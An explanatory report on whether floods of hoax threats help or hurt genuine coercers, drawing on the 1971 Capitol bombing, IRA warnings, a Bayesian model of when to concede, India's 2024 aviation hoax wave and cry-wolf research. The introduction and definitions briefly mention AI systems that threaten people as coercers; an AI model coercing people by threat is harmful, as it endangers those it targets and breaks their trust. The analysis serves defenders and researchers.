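# Whether a flood of hoax threats helps or hurts someone who holds a real one

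## What a threat needs in order to work

Coercion by threat is an attempt to get something from a person or organisation by telling them that harm will follow if they refuse. It depends on the target believing the threat, and many people make threats that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out. When false threats become common, someone with a real one may struggle to be taken seriously. But that person may also benefit if the hoaxes exhaust the police or make it easier to go unnoticed. Which of these effects matters more is a practical question for anyone who receives bomb threats or ransom demands and, more recently, for researchers studying AI systems that threaten people.

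In the early hours of 1 March 1971, a man telephoned the US Capitol switchboard and said the building would blow up in thirty minutes. In Time magazine's wording, he told the operator, "You will get many calls like this, but this one is real." *Weather Underground Bomb Rocks U.S. Capitol, 1971*, a local history page from the Washington public broadcaster WETA, reports that every earlier threatening call had turned out to be a false alarm or a prank. A dynamite bomb went off at 1:32 a.m., 33 minutes after the call, wrecking a men's room but injuring nobody. The Weather Underground, a radical left-wing group, claimed the bombing in the following days.

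The caller seems to have expected the operator to hear the same thing from other people, so he said that he was the exception. That claim is worth almost nothing as evidence, since a prankster can say the same words just as easily. Searching the building would not necessarily have settled the matter either. Shortly before the call, a policeman had inspected the room where the bomb went off and found nothing out of order, as the Harvard Crimson reported in *Bomb Explodes in Capitol; Blast Linked to Laos Invasion*. The caller described the explosion as a protest against President Nixon's involvement in Laos. His only instruction was to evacuate, which appears in a fuller version of the call that the security consultant Scott Stewart (2022) quotes in *Placing Bomb Threats in Perspective*.

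### Threats, warnings, hoaxes and bluffs

A coercive threat is a statement that harm will follow unless the target meets a demand. *The Problem of Bomb Threats in Schools*, a guide for American police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives the example of a student who announces that a bomb will go off in the cafeteria unless the school puts back the vending machines. If the student is able and willing to carry out the threat, he is a genuine coercer, a term that also covers groups and AI systems. The target is whoever decides whether to concede, here the head of the school. The defender, usually a police force or a security team, decides what to check and protect. Leverage is the concession a coercer can expect to obtain, taking into account the chance of a refusal.

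A warning is a statement that an attack is already under way. It is usually meant to get people out, and it need not carry a demand. On 15 June 1996 the Provisional IRA, the militant group then fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, parked a truck bomb in central Manchester and telephoned emergency lines and news organisations to say where it was and roughly when it would explode. The police had about ninety minutes to evacuate the 75,000 to 80,000 people in the city centre. The explosion killed no one but did roughly £1 billion of damage. In *The Bomber Who Calls Ahead*, a dissertation that draws on interviews with former militants and police, Brown (2015) attributes such calls to two motives. Killing civilians loses a group the support of the people it relies on for shelter and money, and an evacuation costs the government a good deal even if nobody dies.

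A hoax is a false threat or warning from someone other than the real coercer. In 2002, Michigan authorities charged a mathematics teacher with phoning a bomb threat to a middle school; she had reportedly told police that she wanted the day off. A bluff is a false threat or warning from a party that also makes real ones. Mahoney (2021), in a review of Brown's later book *Force Of Words*, quotes a former IRA member who thought that issuing false warnings alongside one real bomb would triple the bomb's effect.

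Brown himself would call those extra IRA calls hoaxes. He sorts militants' threats by timing and truthfulness. A false threat of immediate violence is a hoax, and a false threat about a later date is a bluff. He keeps the word "prank" for outsiders. That suits a study of what militants do, but the sender matters more than the timing when the question is how other people's lies affect someone making a real threat. A group can cut back its own bluffs when they start to damage its credibility, but it can't control false threats from outsiders, such as a teacher who wants a day off.

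### Why bomb warnings are only a partial guide to extortion

Militant bomb warnings are among the best-documented cases of real messages about violence arriving among false ones. Some of their lessons apply to extortion, because in both cases the receiver has to judge a stranger's claim when most such claims are false. Others don't, because a warner wants people to leave, while an extorter wants a concession and threatens harm only if the target refuses.

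*Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018) borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Gunderson to show the difference between a warning and a threat. A dancer who tells his partner that he will accidentally step on her foot unless she keeps time is warning her. If he says he will do it on purpose, he is threatening her. Someone who warns only vouches for the truth of a statement, while someone who threatens commits himself to a future act that depends on the hearer's response. The Capitol caller was giving a warning, since his bomb was already in place when he phoned and he asked the operator for nothing.

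A bomb warning can work with less belief than an extortion demand. Police can reasonably clear a building on a modest suspicion, since an unnecessary evacuation does far less harm than leaving people beside a bomb. A target facing a demand for a large payment or a change of policy will want to be much surer. The parties' interests also differ between the two cases. When a warning is given, both sides want people out of the way, and Brown found that the IRA and the Basque separatist group ETA cooperated with the governments they were fighting so that true warnings would stand out. An extorter and a target may both want to establish that a threat is real, but they remain opposed over the concession.

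Bomb warnings and coercive threats also differ in what people learn afterwards. A bomb warning with a stated time can be checked once that time has passed, because by then the bomb has exploded, the police have found it, or neither has happened. When a target gives in to a coercive threat, no harm follows whether the threat was real or a hoax, so a target that pays may never learn which it was. Past cases are therefore less useful for estimating how many extortion threats are real than how many bomb warnings are, and least useful where targets conceded most readily.

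### Reaching the target, and convincing it

A threat has to reach its target to work. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a kidnapper who cannot reach the victim's friends or relatives cannot expect a ransom. A law that confined all the friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred might therefore make kidnapping unprofitable, though Schelling allowed that this was perhaps impractical. More generally, a target that can make itself unreachable before anyone makes a threat may deter the threat. A flood of hoaxes could unintentionally have a little of the same effect if the one real demand goes unread among the false ones.

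The target must also believe that the sender is able and willing to do the harm. Willingness is often harder to establish. Once a threat has failed, carrying it out may gain the threatener nothing and do him great harm, and the target knows this. Schelling's answer was commitment, in which the threatener arranges his own incentives so that he would have reason to follow through, for instance by staking his reputation. But a reputation has to carry over from one dispute to the next, which is a difficulty for an anonymous coercer but not for a government. If anybody can telephone in the group's name, staking that name does little to make a threat credible. Schelling's analysis mostly assumes that the target knows who is speaking, and hoaxes make the target doubt this before he can consider whether the threatener is committed.

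A target that believes a threat still has no reason to concede unless it expects that conceding will prevent the harm. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), cite Schelling's example of a sentry who says "One more step and I shoot", which gives the other person a choice only if the sentry will hold fire when they stop. They asked US citizens how they would respond to Chinese demands in a hypothetical dispute, varying China's power and its record of restraint. Respondents were more willing to comply when both the threat and the promise of restraint were credible. Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable but the promise less so, while a record of restraint made the promise more believable.

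Answering questions about an imaginary crisis is different from deciding whether to pay in a real one. Still, real coercers often fail. Even strong, well-known states get their way only about a third of the time, according to the publisher's summary of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion*. Pauly blames many of the failures on targets who expected punishment whatever they did. The book's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, applies the argument to ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack hit 230,000 computers in 150 countries and demanded ransoms of $300 to $600. Nobody could doubt the attackers' ability, since the files were already unreadable. A week later, only about three hundred victims had paid, about $95,000 in total.

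Pauly's explanation is that nothing assured the victims of getting their files back, and in fact the attackers made little effort to restore them. This can hardly be the only reason. Some victims presumably had copies or did not think the files were worth $300, and Pauly notes that people pay more readily when the ransom is cheap or they need the files urgently, as a hospital does. Still, when attackers demanded $76,000 from the city of Baltimore in 2019, the mayor refused partly because there was no guarantee of recovering the files.

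Hoaxes can also damage this expectation without making the target doubt the danger. Pauly observes that a target will not concede to one party if others are going to punish it anyway. His cases involve allies and domestic rivals who can act on their own. If five strangers each claim to control the same bomb and each names a price, the target may be certain that the bomb exists and still have no good reason to pay any particular one of them.

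### Three aims, and how hoaxes bear on them

All of this concerns an actor who wants a concession. Hoaxes seem to hurt such an actor, because they give the target reasons to doubt the demand and whether conceding to this sender will help.

Other dangerous actors want disruption, such as empty buildings, cancelled trains and frightened officials. Hoaxes can create disruption without any effort from these actors, as long as defenders keep reacting. In *Reply to Reporters' Questions About the Bombing in the United States Capitol*, given on the day of the bombing, President Richard Nixon (1971) said the greater risk lay in closing public buildings out of fear, since violent people wanted that. The disruption a false message causes depends partly on how its recipients respond. In December 2015 an emailed hoax led Los Angeles to cancel school for more than 640,000 students, one of whom died when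 a city bus hit him on the way home. New York received a very similar email the same day, judged it implausible and, as Stewart recounts, ignored it.

An actor who instead wants to attack unnoticed does not need anyone to believe a threat. Hoaxes matter to him only if they divert the defenders' attention or help him blend in. Attackers usually seem to give no warning. The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives recorded 1,055 incidents of bombs in schools between January 1990 and February 2002, and only 14 came with a warning to the school or other authorities.

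Real school bomb threats also appear to be rare, judging by that last number. One Maryland school district reported 150 bomb threats in the 1997–98 school year, more than ten times the number of genuine warnings recorded for the whole country in twelve years. People often repeat that 90 percent of school bomb threats are pranks, but the police guide says the figure could not be traced to any particular study. If the federal count is close to complete, the true share of pranks must be a good deal higher.

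A large number of false threats could change a genuine coercer's prospects through four effects:

- Discounting is a reasoned lowering of belief in each threat because most threats are false, and simple probability gives the size of the drop.
- Desensitisation is a weaker reaction that repeated false alarms produce, whether or not the odds justify it.
- Exhaustion is a shortage of people, time or equipment to check the threats that arrive.
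- Cover is the protection from detection or blame that a real actor gets from being one among many.

Discounting and desensitisation both hurt a coercer who needs the target to believe the threat, though desensitisation may help an attacker who would rather nobody reacted. Exhaustion and cover mainly affect the defender, so they could help a dangerous actor whose demands nobody believes.

The strength of these effects depends heavily on whether real and false senders look alike. In signalling theory, senders pool when real and false ones behave the same way, so that nobody can tell them apart, and separate when they behave differently. A shop that accepts returns without a receipt has the same problem. Customers who have lost the receipt and thieves who never had one tell the same story, so the assistant can't tell them apart by it. If the shop asks to see the bank card that paid for the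 goods, most honest customers can produce it and most thieves cannot. The Capitol operator had only the caller's story to go on. Some militant groups attached code words to their warnings to try to distinguish them from hoaxes.

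## How hoaxes lower belief in a real demand

A target that cannot tell one threat from another can still estimate the odds that a threat is real. If twenty threats arrive in a year and one comes from someone able and willing to carry it out, each has a one in twenty chance of being real, and the target can ask whether that chance justifies the cost of conceding. The model below, which is original to this report, puts this reasoning into formulas. It combines Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, with a comparison of expected costs. Its dollar figures are illustrative.

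### The chance that a threat is real

Suppose that n hoaxes arrive for every real threat. Before reading a message, the target should put the odds that it is real at 1 to n. Now suppose the message comes with a sample of the company's confidential files. If half of all genuine coercers can supply such a sample and only one hoaxer in two hundred can, the sample accompanies real threats a hundred times as often as hoaxes, so the likelihood ratio L is 100. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by L, which makes them L to n. As a probability, the chance that the threat is real is

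p = L / (L + n)

When L is 1, the evidence does not help tell a real threat from a hoax, and p is 1/(1 + n). The Capitol caller's assurance that his call was the real one had an L of about 1. At that level, one hoax for each real threat lowers p to 50 percent, and nineteen lower it to 5 percent. In general, p is 50 percent when n equals L, so if a coercer's evidence has an L of 100, it takes 100 hoaxes for each real threat to lower p to 50 percent.

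Missing evidence also lowers belief in a demand. In the example, half of genuine coercers send no sample, but nearly all hoaxers send none, so a message without one has an L of about 0.5. With nineteen hoaxes per real threat, the chance that such a message is real falls from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. If more of the real coercers sent samples, that chance would be lower still.

### When conceding is worth the price

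Let H be the harm, C the cost of conceding, and q the chance that conceding prevents the harm if the threat is real. A target that refuses can expect to lose pH. A target that concedes loses C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − q)H, because the coercer may take the money and do the harm anyway. Conceding is the cheaper course if

p·q·H > C

Putting the formula for p into this condition and solving for n gives the break-even hoax ratio, above which the target should refuse:

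n = L(qH/C − 1)

Suppose a real threat would cause $100 million in harm, and paying the $2.5 million demanded has an even chance of preventing it. The expected benefit of paying a real demand is then 20 times its cost (qH/C = 20). If the target can't distinguish the real demand from hoaxes, it should stop paying once there are more than 19 hoaxes per real threat. If the real demand comes with evidence that is 100 times as likely to accompany a real threat as a hoax (L = 100), the limit rises to 1,900.

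By the same condition, a target should be willing to pay at most p·q·H. Hoaxes lower this amount, which is the upper limit on the coercer's leverage.

| Hoaxes per real threat | Chance real (L = 1) | Most worth paying (L = 1) | Chance real (L = 100) | Most worth paying (L = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $50 million | 100% | $50 million |
| 19 | 5% | $2.5 million | 84% | $42 million |
| 199 | 0.5% | $250,000 | 33% | $16.7 million |
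| 1,900 | 0.05% | about $26,000 | 5% | $2.5 million |

Early hoaxes hurt a coercer without proof more than later ones do, and the first nineteen cut the amount he could have demanded by 95 percent. He can try to compensate by asking for less, since a demand for $250,000 stays worth paying until there are 199 hoaxes per real threat, but that is only a tenth of the money.

A target that doubts the threat may also doubt that the coercer will keep his promise, which gives it even less reason to pay. If the chance that payment prevents the harm drops from 50 percent to 5 percent, as it might for a target that has heard about WannaCry's victims, the break-even ratio for the $2.5 million demand falls from 19 hoaxes per real threat to one. If that chance is below 2.5 percent, the target should refuse even if it has never received a hoax.

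These numbers rest on four assumptions. The target knows n or can estimate it, it cares only about its expected losses, it must either concede or do nothing, and its decision today doesn't affect the demands it receives later. The last assumption is clearly false in many cases, and relaxing it makes conceding look worse. If the first payment attracted two hoaxes that the target also paid, and no further demands, conceding would cost $7.5 million in total, and the break-even ratio would fall from 19 to below 6.

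Targets would also struggle to know n, since those that pay may never learn which threats were real. The Indian airline case below illustrates a related problem for targets that have received only hoaxes so far.

### Hoaxers who copy the demand for money

So far n has been fixed. But if targets pay when they cannot verify a threat, other people have a reason to send hoaxes making the same demand. Suppose each hoax costs its sender k, the effort of sending it plus the expected punishment (the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught), and that the sender receives all of C if the target pays.

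While the chance of payment is above k/C, a hoax earns more on average than it costs, so more people send them. Each new hoax lowers p and makes targets less willing to pay. Once the chance of payment falls below k/C, hoaxes lose money on average and people stop sending them. The chance of payment therefore settles at k/C. If a hoax costs $5,000 and the demand is for $2.5 million, that is one payment in every 500 demands.

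A single target would pay every unproven demand if hoaxes were just below the break-even ratio, and none if they were just above it. In the stable outcome, hoaxes rise to that ratio, where the target is indifferent between paying and refusing, and the target pays occasionally, at the rate k/C. When there are many targets with different amounts to lose, those with less at stake stop paying as hoaxes accumulate, until only one demand in 500 succeeds.

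A genuine coercer who can prove nothing has the same one in 500 chance of being paid, since his message looks like all the others. On average he collects C × k/C = k, or $5,000, which is only what a hoax costs. Changing the size of his demand doesn't help, because halving it, for example, doubles his chance of being paid and leaves the average the same.

The genuine coercer is worse off than the hoaxers. They break even at $5,000, while he has presumably spent more than that to acquire the means to do harm. A coercer who only wants money would do better to drop the capability and send hoaxes, or to find evidence that hoaxers cannot copy, which a later section discusses. If enough genuine coercers leave, p falls further and targets have no reason to pay any unproven demand.

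Harsher punishment for hoaxers helps genuine coercers by driving out hoaxes and making the remaining threats more believable. It raises k, and so raises the payment rate at which hoaxers stop entering. If k went from $5,000 to $50,000, one unproven demand in 50 would succeed, and the genuine coercer's average takings would rise tenfold. This is a weak argument for leniency, since hoaxes do harm of their own and the police can punish genuine coercers as well.

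In practice, k depends more on whether hoaxers are caught than on how severe the law is. BOOM's *Government Introduces Strict Penalties for Hoax Bomb Threats to Flights* describes Indian rules under which fines range from 100,000 rupees, about $1,200, for an individual to 10 million rupees for a large organisation, and the aviation security regulator can ban hoaxers from flying. But airlines in the state of Karnataka received 94 hoax bomb threats between 2021 and 20 July 2025, and a minister said the police had arrested nobody for them (NDTV, 2025). If one hoaxer in a hundred paid the minimum fine, the expected cost of a hoax would rise by $12. Schoolchildren seem to be easier to catch. The Maryland school district with 150 bomb threats in a year reported 55 arrests for them, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. A false bomb threat is a federal offence in the United States,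 with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

The result also assumes that many people are willing to commit a serious crime for an average profit close to zero. There may be few such people. If so, new hoaxers stop appearing before the payment rate falls to k/C, and a real demand earns more than k. The ratio k/C is best read as the rate that imitation pushes payment towards if imitators are numerous and all of them want money.

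### Hoaxers who want disruption

Many hoaxers want something other than money, such as an evacuation or a diverted flight. Suppose a hoaxer values this disruption at b, and the authorities order it in response to a fraction r of threats. He will keep sending hoaxes as long as r·b is greater than k, whether or not anyone pays a ransom. Hoaxes can then rise far beyond the break-even ratio, and the chance that a target pays an unproven demand can fall to zero. Refusing to pay does not discourage these hoaxers, so a genuine coercer does worse among them than among hoaxers who want money.

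A demand for money may be evidence that a threat is real, because someone who only wants an empty building has no need to name a price. If 90 percent of genuine coercers ask for payment and 3 percent of hoaxers do, a demand has a likelihood ratio (L) of 30. This helps the genuine coercer only until hoaxers add demands too, which takes one more sentence.

It is often hard to know which kind of hoaxer sent a threat. In the first week of November 2026, bomb threats against dozens of flights in Europe led to searches, diversions, emergency landings and some military escorts. Nobody found a bomb. ABC News' *What to know about the hoax bomb threats that targeted flights* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the authorities did not know who had sent the threats, whether they were connected or what the senders wanted. The sender of an email to airport authorities in Rome claimed to be an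 anti-feminist group. Jacob Funk Kirkegaard, of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, thought the aim was to spread chaos and doubt about the reliability of air travel. Matthew Borie, whose company advises airlines on threats, thought the threats could have come from copycats, a single persistent sender or state-backed operations.

If Kirkegaard is right, a policy of never paying would not have prevented any of the messages. Only a smaller reaction reduces what such a hoaxer gains, and reacting less is dangerous if one of the threats is real.

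### Threats of catastrophe

One objection to this discounting is that a large enough harm can make up for any amount of doubt, because the condition for conceding multiplies p by H. Suppose somebody threatens to cause $10 trillion of damage and asks for the same $2.5 million. With q still at one half, the break-even ratio is about two million hoaxes per real threat, so the target should apparently pay a stranger who has one chance in two million of telling the truth. Philosophers discuss an extreme version called Pascal's mugging, in which the stranger has no evidence and names stakes high enough to outweigh disbelief.

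The objection is right that a target facing enormous harm shouldn't ignore a threat merely because most threats are false. But it treats n as fixed while H grows, and there are good reasons to think that n grows too. A hoaxer can claim to be able to cause $10 trillion of damage as easily as a smaller amount, but few genuine coercers could cause that much. So p should fall as the claimed harm rises, and p·H may not rise at all unless the threat comes with evidence.

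A policy of paying would also attract the hoaxes that defeat it. If the target pays everyone who makes the claim, hoaxers will keep arriving as long as $2.5 million exceeds the cost of sending a message. Once there are two million demands for each real one, the target has paid $5 trillion per real threat, which equals the expected harm that the payments prevent (half of $10 trillion). The higher stakes raise the number of hoaxes that the target can rationally tolerate, but the number of hoaxes can rise just as much.

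This reply is weaker when nobody else could copy the threat, or when the target faces the choice only once and can keep its decision secret. A demand backed by real evidence of a catastrophic capability deserves a serious response, though not necessarily a concession, even if the probability that the threat is real would be far too low to justify one for a smaller harm.

### Precautions and concessions

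The condition p·q·H > C compares conceding with doing nothing, but targets nearly always have other options. They can search the building, guard the plant, restore files from backups or improve screening at the door. For a catastrophic threat, money is usually better spent on these precautions than on a concession, because one precaution can protect against many threats, while a concession at best deals with the one person who receives it.

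Suppose a precaution costs D a year and prevents a fraction s of the harm from any real attack. If m is the number of real attacks to expect in a year, the precaution is worth having when

s·m·H > D

Whether a precaution is worth paying for does not depend on the ratio of hoaxes to real threats. If a target expects one real attack every twenty years, causing $100 million of harm, a precaution that prevents 40 percent of that harm is worth up to $2 million a year. The precaution also works against attackers who make no threat, who are the great majority in the American figures on bombs in schools.

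Conceding encourages further demands from the same coercer and from anyone who hears about the payment, and it leaves the bomb or the stolen files in the coercer's hands. It can still be right when p is high, no precaution would work in time, and the coercer has good reason to keep his word, but those conditions are much harder to meet than a large H.

When the target takes precautions separately for each message, however, the total cost rises with n. Searching an aircraft costs money every time, and a large enough flood of threats can exceed what the defenders are able to check. The searches also cause disruption, which may be what a hoaxer wants. A defender therefore has reasons to keep its general precautions constant while varying its response to individual threats, which is roughly what India's aviation authorities did in the autumn of 2024.

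### How India changed its rules during a flood

India has a standing procedure for deciding which aviation bomb threats to believe. When a threat arrives, a Bomb Threat Assessment Committee meets at a designated airport, with officials from the aviation security regulator, the police, the airport and the airline. The committee declares the threat either "specific" (serious) or "non-specific" (a hoax). If the threat is specific, the aircraft may be diverted and moved to an isolated parking bay, and all the passengers and their belongings may be checked again.

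*Threats to Airlines* (2025), from India's Ministry of Civil Aviation, lists 4 hoaxes against airlines in 2020, 2 in 2021, 13 in 2022, 71 in 2023 and 728 in 2024. Most of the 2024 increase came in a burst that began in mid-October. The authorities at first responded to individual messages at great expense. According to the BBC's *Hoax bomb threats spark panic for Indian airlines*, posts from one X account delayed or diverted three international flights out of Mumbai on a single day, and police detained a teenager in connection with the case. A day later, Singapore sent two fighter jets to escort an Air India Express plane away from populated areas, and a flight from Delhi to Chicago landed in Canada as a precaution. The South China Morning Post reported the civil aviation minister as saying that international guidelines required security agencies to follow set procedures once a threat had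 arrived.

Experts widely regard specificity as the best guide to how serious a bomb threat is, although, according to the American police guide on school threats, no formal research confirms or refutes this. Part of the trouble was that the Indian committees had followed the same idea and treated threats that named particular flights as specific. But flight numbers are public, and in October 2024 many hoaxers copied lists of them into their posts. In the model's terms, the committees had assumed that this detail had a high L, but its L turned out to be about 1 or lower.

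The regulator issued new criteria on 19 October. Rediff's *New rules* (2024) reports that the committee must now try to establish who is making the threat, whether the sender belongs to a terrorist or banned organisation, and what the motive might be. It also considers the political situation, whether a prominent person is on board, whether the account is verified or anonymous, and whether the same account has threatened other flights. A senior security officer told the Press Trust of India that in most cases one account had issued several threats with flight numbers, which the old practice would have classed as specific. Within days, the officer said, the committees had used the new criteria to declare threats against more than 400 flights to be hoaxes.

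Officials were discounting threats rather than becoming desensitised to them, since they wrote down their reasons for believing some messages less than others. They also kept checking. The Week's *2024 saw highest-ever hoax bomb threats against Indian aviation max through X* (2025) cites an official report, obtained by the Press Trust of India, that counted 1,019 threats to the aviation sector in 2024, 687 of them in October. The agencies judged 86 percent non-specific and 8 percent specific, and no committee met for the remaining 6 percent. All the threats were hoaxes, but a senior officer said that security staff had made at least limited checks each time.

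Grading the response may have saved a large amount of money. Airlines estimated that a full response to one hoax cost about 30 million rupees, or some $350,000. At that rate, responding fully to all 1,019 threats would have cost around $360 million, compared with about $29 million for the 8 percent classed as specific. These figures are rough because one message could name several flights and the estimate is the airlines' own.

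Official totals for the year also differ. In November 2024 the government told parliament that airlines had received 999 hoax threats by the middle of that month (Daily Excelsior, *Airlines got 999 hoax bomb threats till Nov 14 this year*, 2024), but it later gave a total of 728 for the full year. Perhaps one figure counts messages and the other counts threatened flights. All the series show the same sudden rise.

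A full response can still be worth its cost after a thousand hoaxes in a row. When none of N independent cases is real, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3/N, with 95 percent confidence. For 1,019 threats, this is 0.3 percent. If a bomb on an airliner would do harm equivalent to $500 million, and a full response would certainly find it, a 0.3 percent chance justifies spending up to $1.5 million, four times the airlines' estimate. The actual limit is higher, because many of the threats came from the same senders and were not independent.

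So the run of hoaxes alone could not justify the lighter response, but evidence about the individual messages could. According to the official report, the accounts were mostly only minutes old when they posted the threats, and a single post often named several airlines and flights. If these features are a hundred times as common among hoaxes as among real threats, L is 0.01, and a 0.3 percent chance becomes 0.003 percent. A full response is then worth only about $15,000. But the factor of a hundred is a guess, and the Indian data cannot supply a better one because they contain no real threats to compare with the hoaxes. For the same reason, nobody knows how often the new criteria would dismiss a real bomb, and any rule that dismisses more threats will look like an improvement when it is judged on a year of only hoaxes.

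Along with the new criteria, the government tightened security in ways that did not depend on any particular threat. The ministry's *Bomb Threats to Flights* (2024) lists a compulsory 10 percent secondary check at the boarding ladder for all flights, closer monitoring of non-scheduled flights and more surveillance at cargo terminals. These measures would have applied to an attacker who posted no threat and to one whose threat the committee had dismissed.

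Threats against the sector fell quickly, from 687 in October 2024 to 51 in November. NDTV reports 69 hoaxes against airlines between January and 20 July 2025, which is still a faster rate than in 2023. The timing fits the idea that hoaxers who want disruption give up when they get less of it. But the new criteria came at the same time as police investigations and heavy publicity, and a burst of copycat messages might have died out anyway.

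Indian authorities still react strongly to some threats. On 11 November 2026, a crew member found a handwritten note in the lavatory of an Air India plane in Kolkata, warning of a hijacking about half an hour later. All 105 passengers had to get off, and the flight left about seven hours late, according to Prokerala's *Air India passenger held over hoax hijack threat on Kolkata-Mumbai flight* (2026). The note was also a hoax, but it was reasonable to take it more seriously than an anonymous post, because whoever left it had been inside the aircraft, while someone who posts a threat anonymously may never have been near an airport.

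### Why governments may keep answering

In Brown's game-theoretic model of militant bomb warnings, a government stops responding if outsiders' pranks become frequent enough and it cannot tell them from the militants' own messages. He reports that interviews with police in Northern Ireland and Spain support the model, though in both places the militants helped the authorities recognise true warnings. In the Indian case, the committee had no such help in judging a post from a new account, but it still sent people to look.

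Defenders probably keep responding to threats for two reasons. First, they can scale down a search by degrees, from a full evacuation to a quick look, so a defender whose belief has fallen by 90 percent can reduce its effort without stopping. Second, Brown finds that governments are more likely to ignore warnings when they face little political accountability for ignoring one that proves true. An official who would lose his job over a missed bomb has a personal reason to keep checking, even when the chance of a real bomb is too low to convince someone with no stake in the outcome.

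A target deciding whether to pay has less room for compromise. It can bargain over the price, but even a small payment to a hoaxer is a loss and encourages others to try, and a company's directors are at least as likely to be blamed for paying a fraud as for refusing one. Hoaxes can therefore make an unproven demand for money worthless long before they lead the police to stop looking for the bomb.

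## Whether repeated false alarms make people stop reacting

The Indian committees reduced their response for reasons they could write down. Repeated false alarms may also weaken people's reactions without any such reasoning. Suppose an office has had a false bomb alarm every week for a year. An employee is discounting if she stays at her desk because the chance of a bomb no longer justifies ten minutes on the pavement. If she stays even though the chance still justifies leaving, she has become desensitised.

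People may react less after repeated false alarms because they have become desensitised, or because they have reasonably concluded that the next alarm is less likely to be real. Their behaviour looks the same in both cases. To establish desensitisation, a study has to show that people react less than the odds justify, which requires knowing both how likely an alarm is to be real and what people lose by reacting. Few studies of the "cry wolf" effect, as psychologists call it after Aesop's fable, establish both.

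### Ignoring advice worth following

Later researchers regularly cite Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984), an early book of laboratory work on false alarms. It has chapters on the probability of the threat, the pacing of warnings, time pressure, and attempts to restore credibility by explaining what went wrong.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, came closer to comparing people's reactions with the actual odds. They had students decide whether to salt a town's roads. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), the dissertation behind the article, gives the details. Salting cost $1,000 of a virtual budget and an unsalted freezing night cost $5,000, so salting paid whenever the chance of frost was at least 20 percent. On each of 60 nights, a computerised aid gave advice. For some participants it recommended salting once the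 chance of frost reached 10 percent, for others only at 20, 30 or 40 percent. At the lowest threshold 68 percent of its warnings proved false, compared with 53 percent at the highest. The analysis covered 354 people.

The most informative group had an aid that recommended salting at exactly 20 percent. Although 64 percent of the aid's warnings were false, following them was still the best policy, with an expected cost of $920 a night. The participants' own choices had an expected cost of about $1,050, compared with $1,084 for a control group that had a temperature forecast but no advice. The participants therefore captured about a fifth of the advice's value.

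It is less clear that false alarms were to blame. In an earlier version of the experiment, where almost 60 percent of the warnings were false, people followed the advice for an average of three nights before abandoning it. In that time, they could not have carefully estimated the aid's reliability, and a reaction to the warnings would not have worn off much. They may have disliked instructions without reasons. When the aid also stated the chance of frost, the expected cost fell to $991 and people complied more. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent made no significant difference, though it reduced the false-alarm rate only from 64 to 60 percent.

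People who distrust an alarm may also answer it some of the time. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. In probability matching, someone who knows that a quarter of alarms are true answers about a quarter of them. This is usually a poor policy. If the alarms look alike and a 25 percent chance of an emergency justifies answering one, it justifies answering them all. A police force that checked a random quarter of identical-looking threats would miss three-quarters of the real ones.

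### Tornadoes and hurricanes

In May 2011 a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, despite timely and accurate warnings. *The Problem of False Alarms* (Schneier, 2012) quotes the argument that too many sirens had trained residents not to act. This explanation is plausible, but the high death toll alone can't show that earlier false alarms caused it.

Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared false-alarm rates with casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, a false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher went with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. The effect was about as large as that of warning time, so a forecaster who warns earlier but raises more false alarms may save no additional lives. However, casualty figures don't record how people responded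 to the warnings.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of each event what they had done. Their results imply that people in a county with a false-alarm rate ten percentage points higher had roughly 18 percent lower odds of taking any protective action. Having no family emergency plan was associated with as large a drop in those odds as a false-alarm rate 38 points higher.

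Another result from the survey is hard to reconcile with reasoned discounting. On a scale where 10 meant very frequent false alarms, almost two-thirds of respondents rated their own area 1 or 2, although the official rate was over 50 percent in most areas. The official rate did not significantly predict how common people thought false alarms were, once other factors were taken into account, and their opinion did not predict whether they acted. If people were discounting, false alarms should have changed their behaviour by changing their beliefs, but behaviour varied with the official rate and beliefs did not. However, a single rating is a crude measure of belief, and counties with many false alarms may differ in other ways. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution.

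They also cite earlier studies of hurricanes, tornadoes and floods that found no cry-wolf effect. LeClerc mentions evidence that most people who evacuate unnecessarily for a hurricane will leave again the next time. This may be because a hurricane that misses a town has often hit somewhere else, so residents can see that the warning had a basis, whereas a hoax gives them no such evidence.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

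After the Russian invasion of February 2022, the Ukrainian government helped develop a phone app that warned of air raids. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used location data from 17 million devices to measure how far people moved in the minutes after more than 3,000 alerts. People moved quickly to seek shelter in the spring but reacted much less between July and September.

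The researchers checked whether people had merely found other ways to stay safe. If people had switched to nearby basements, their phones should have dropped in altitude after an alert. Phones did this early in the war but hardly at all later. If people had started sheltering indoors behind two walls, as official advice allowed, those who were away from home should have kept reacting, but their response faded almost identically.

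People's reactions to the alerts declined most where they had spent the most time under alert in the previous three weeks. The decline was just as large where fewer recent alerts had been false. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that people discounted the alerts as they learned how far to trust them, because reactions should then have held up better where there had been fewer false alarms.

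This is the best evidence that repeated alarms can dull reactions for reasons other than the odds of danger, but it is not conclusive. People may have discounted alerts because of their record across the country, which a comparison between areas would not detect. They may also have learned that even a true alert seldom meant a missile would hit their own street. Against these explanations, people reacted about half as strongly when they were 275 kilometres further from the front, although Van Dijcke and colleagues expected the chance of a bombing to vary little within an alert region.

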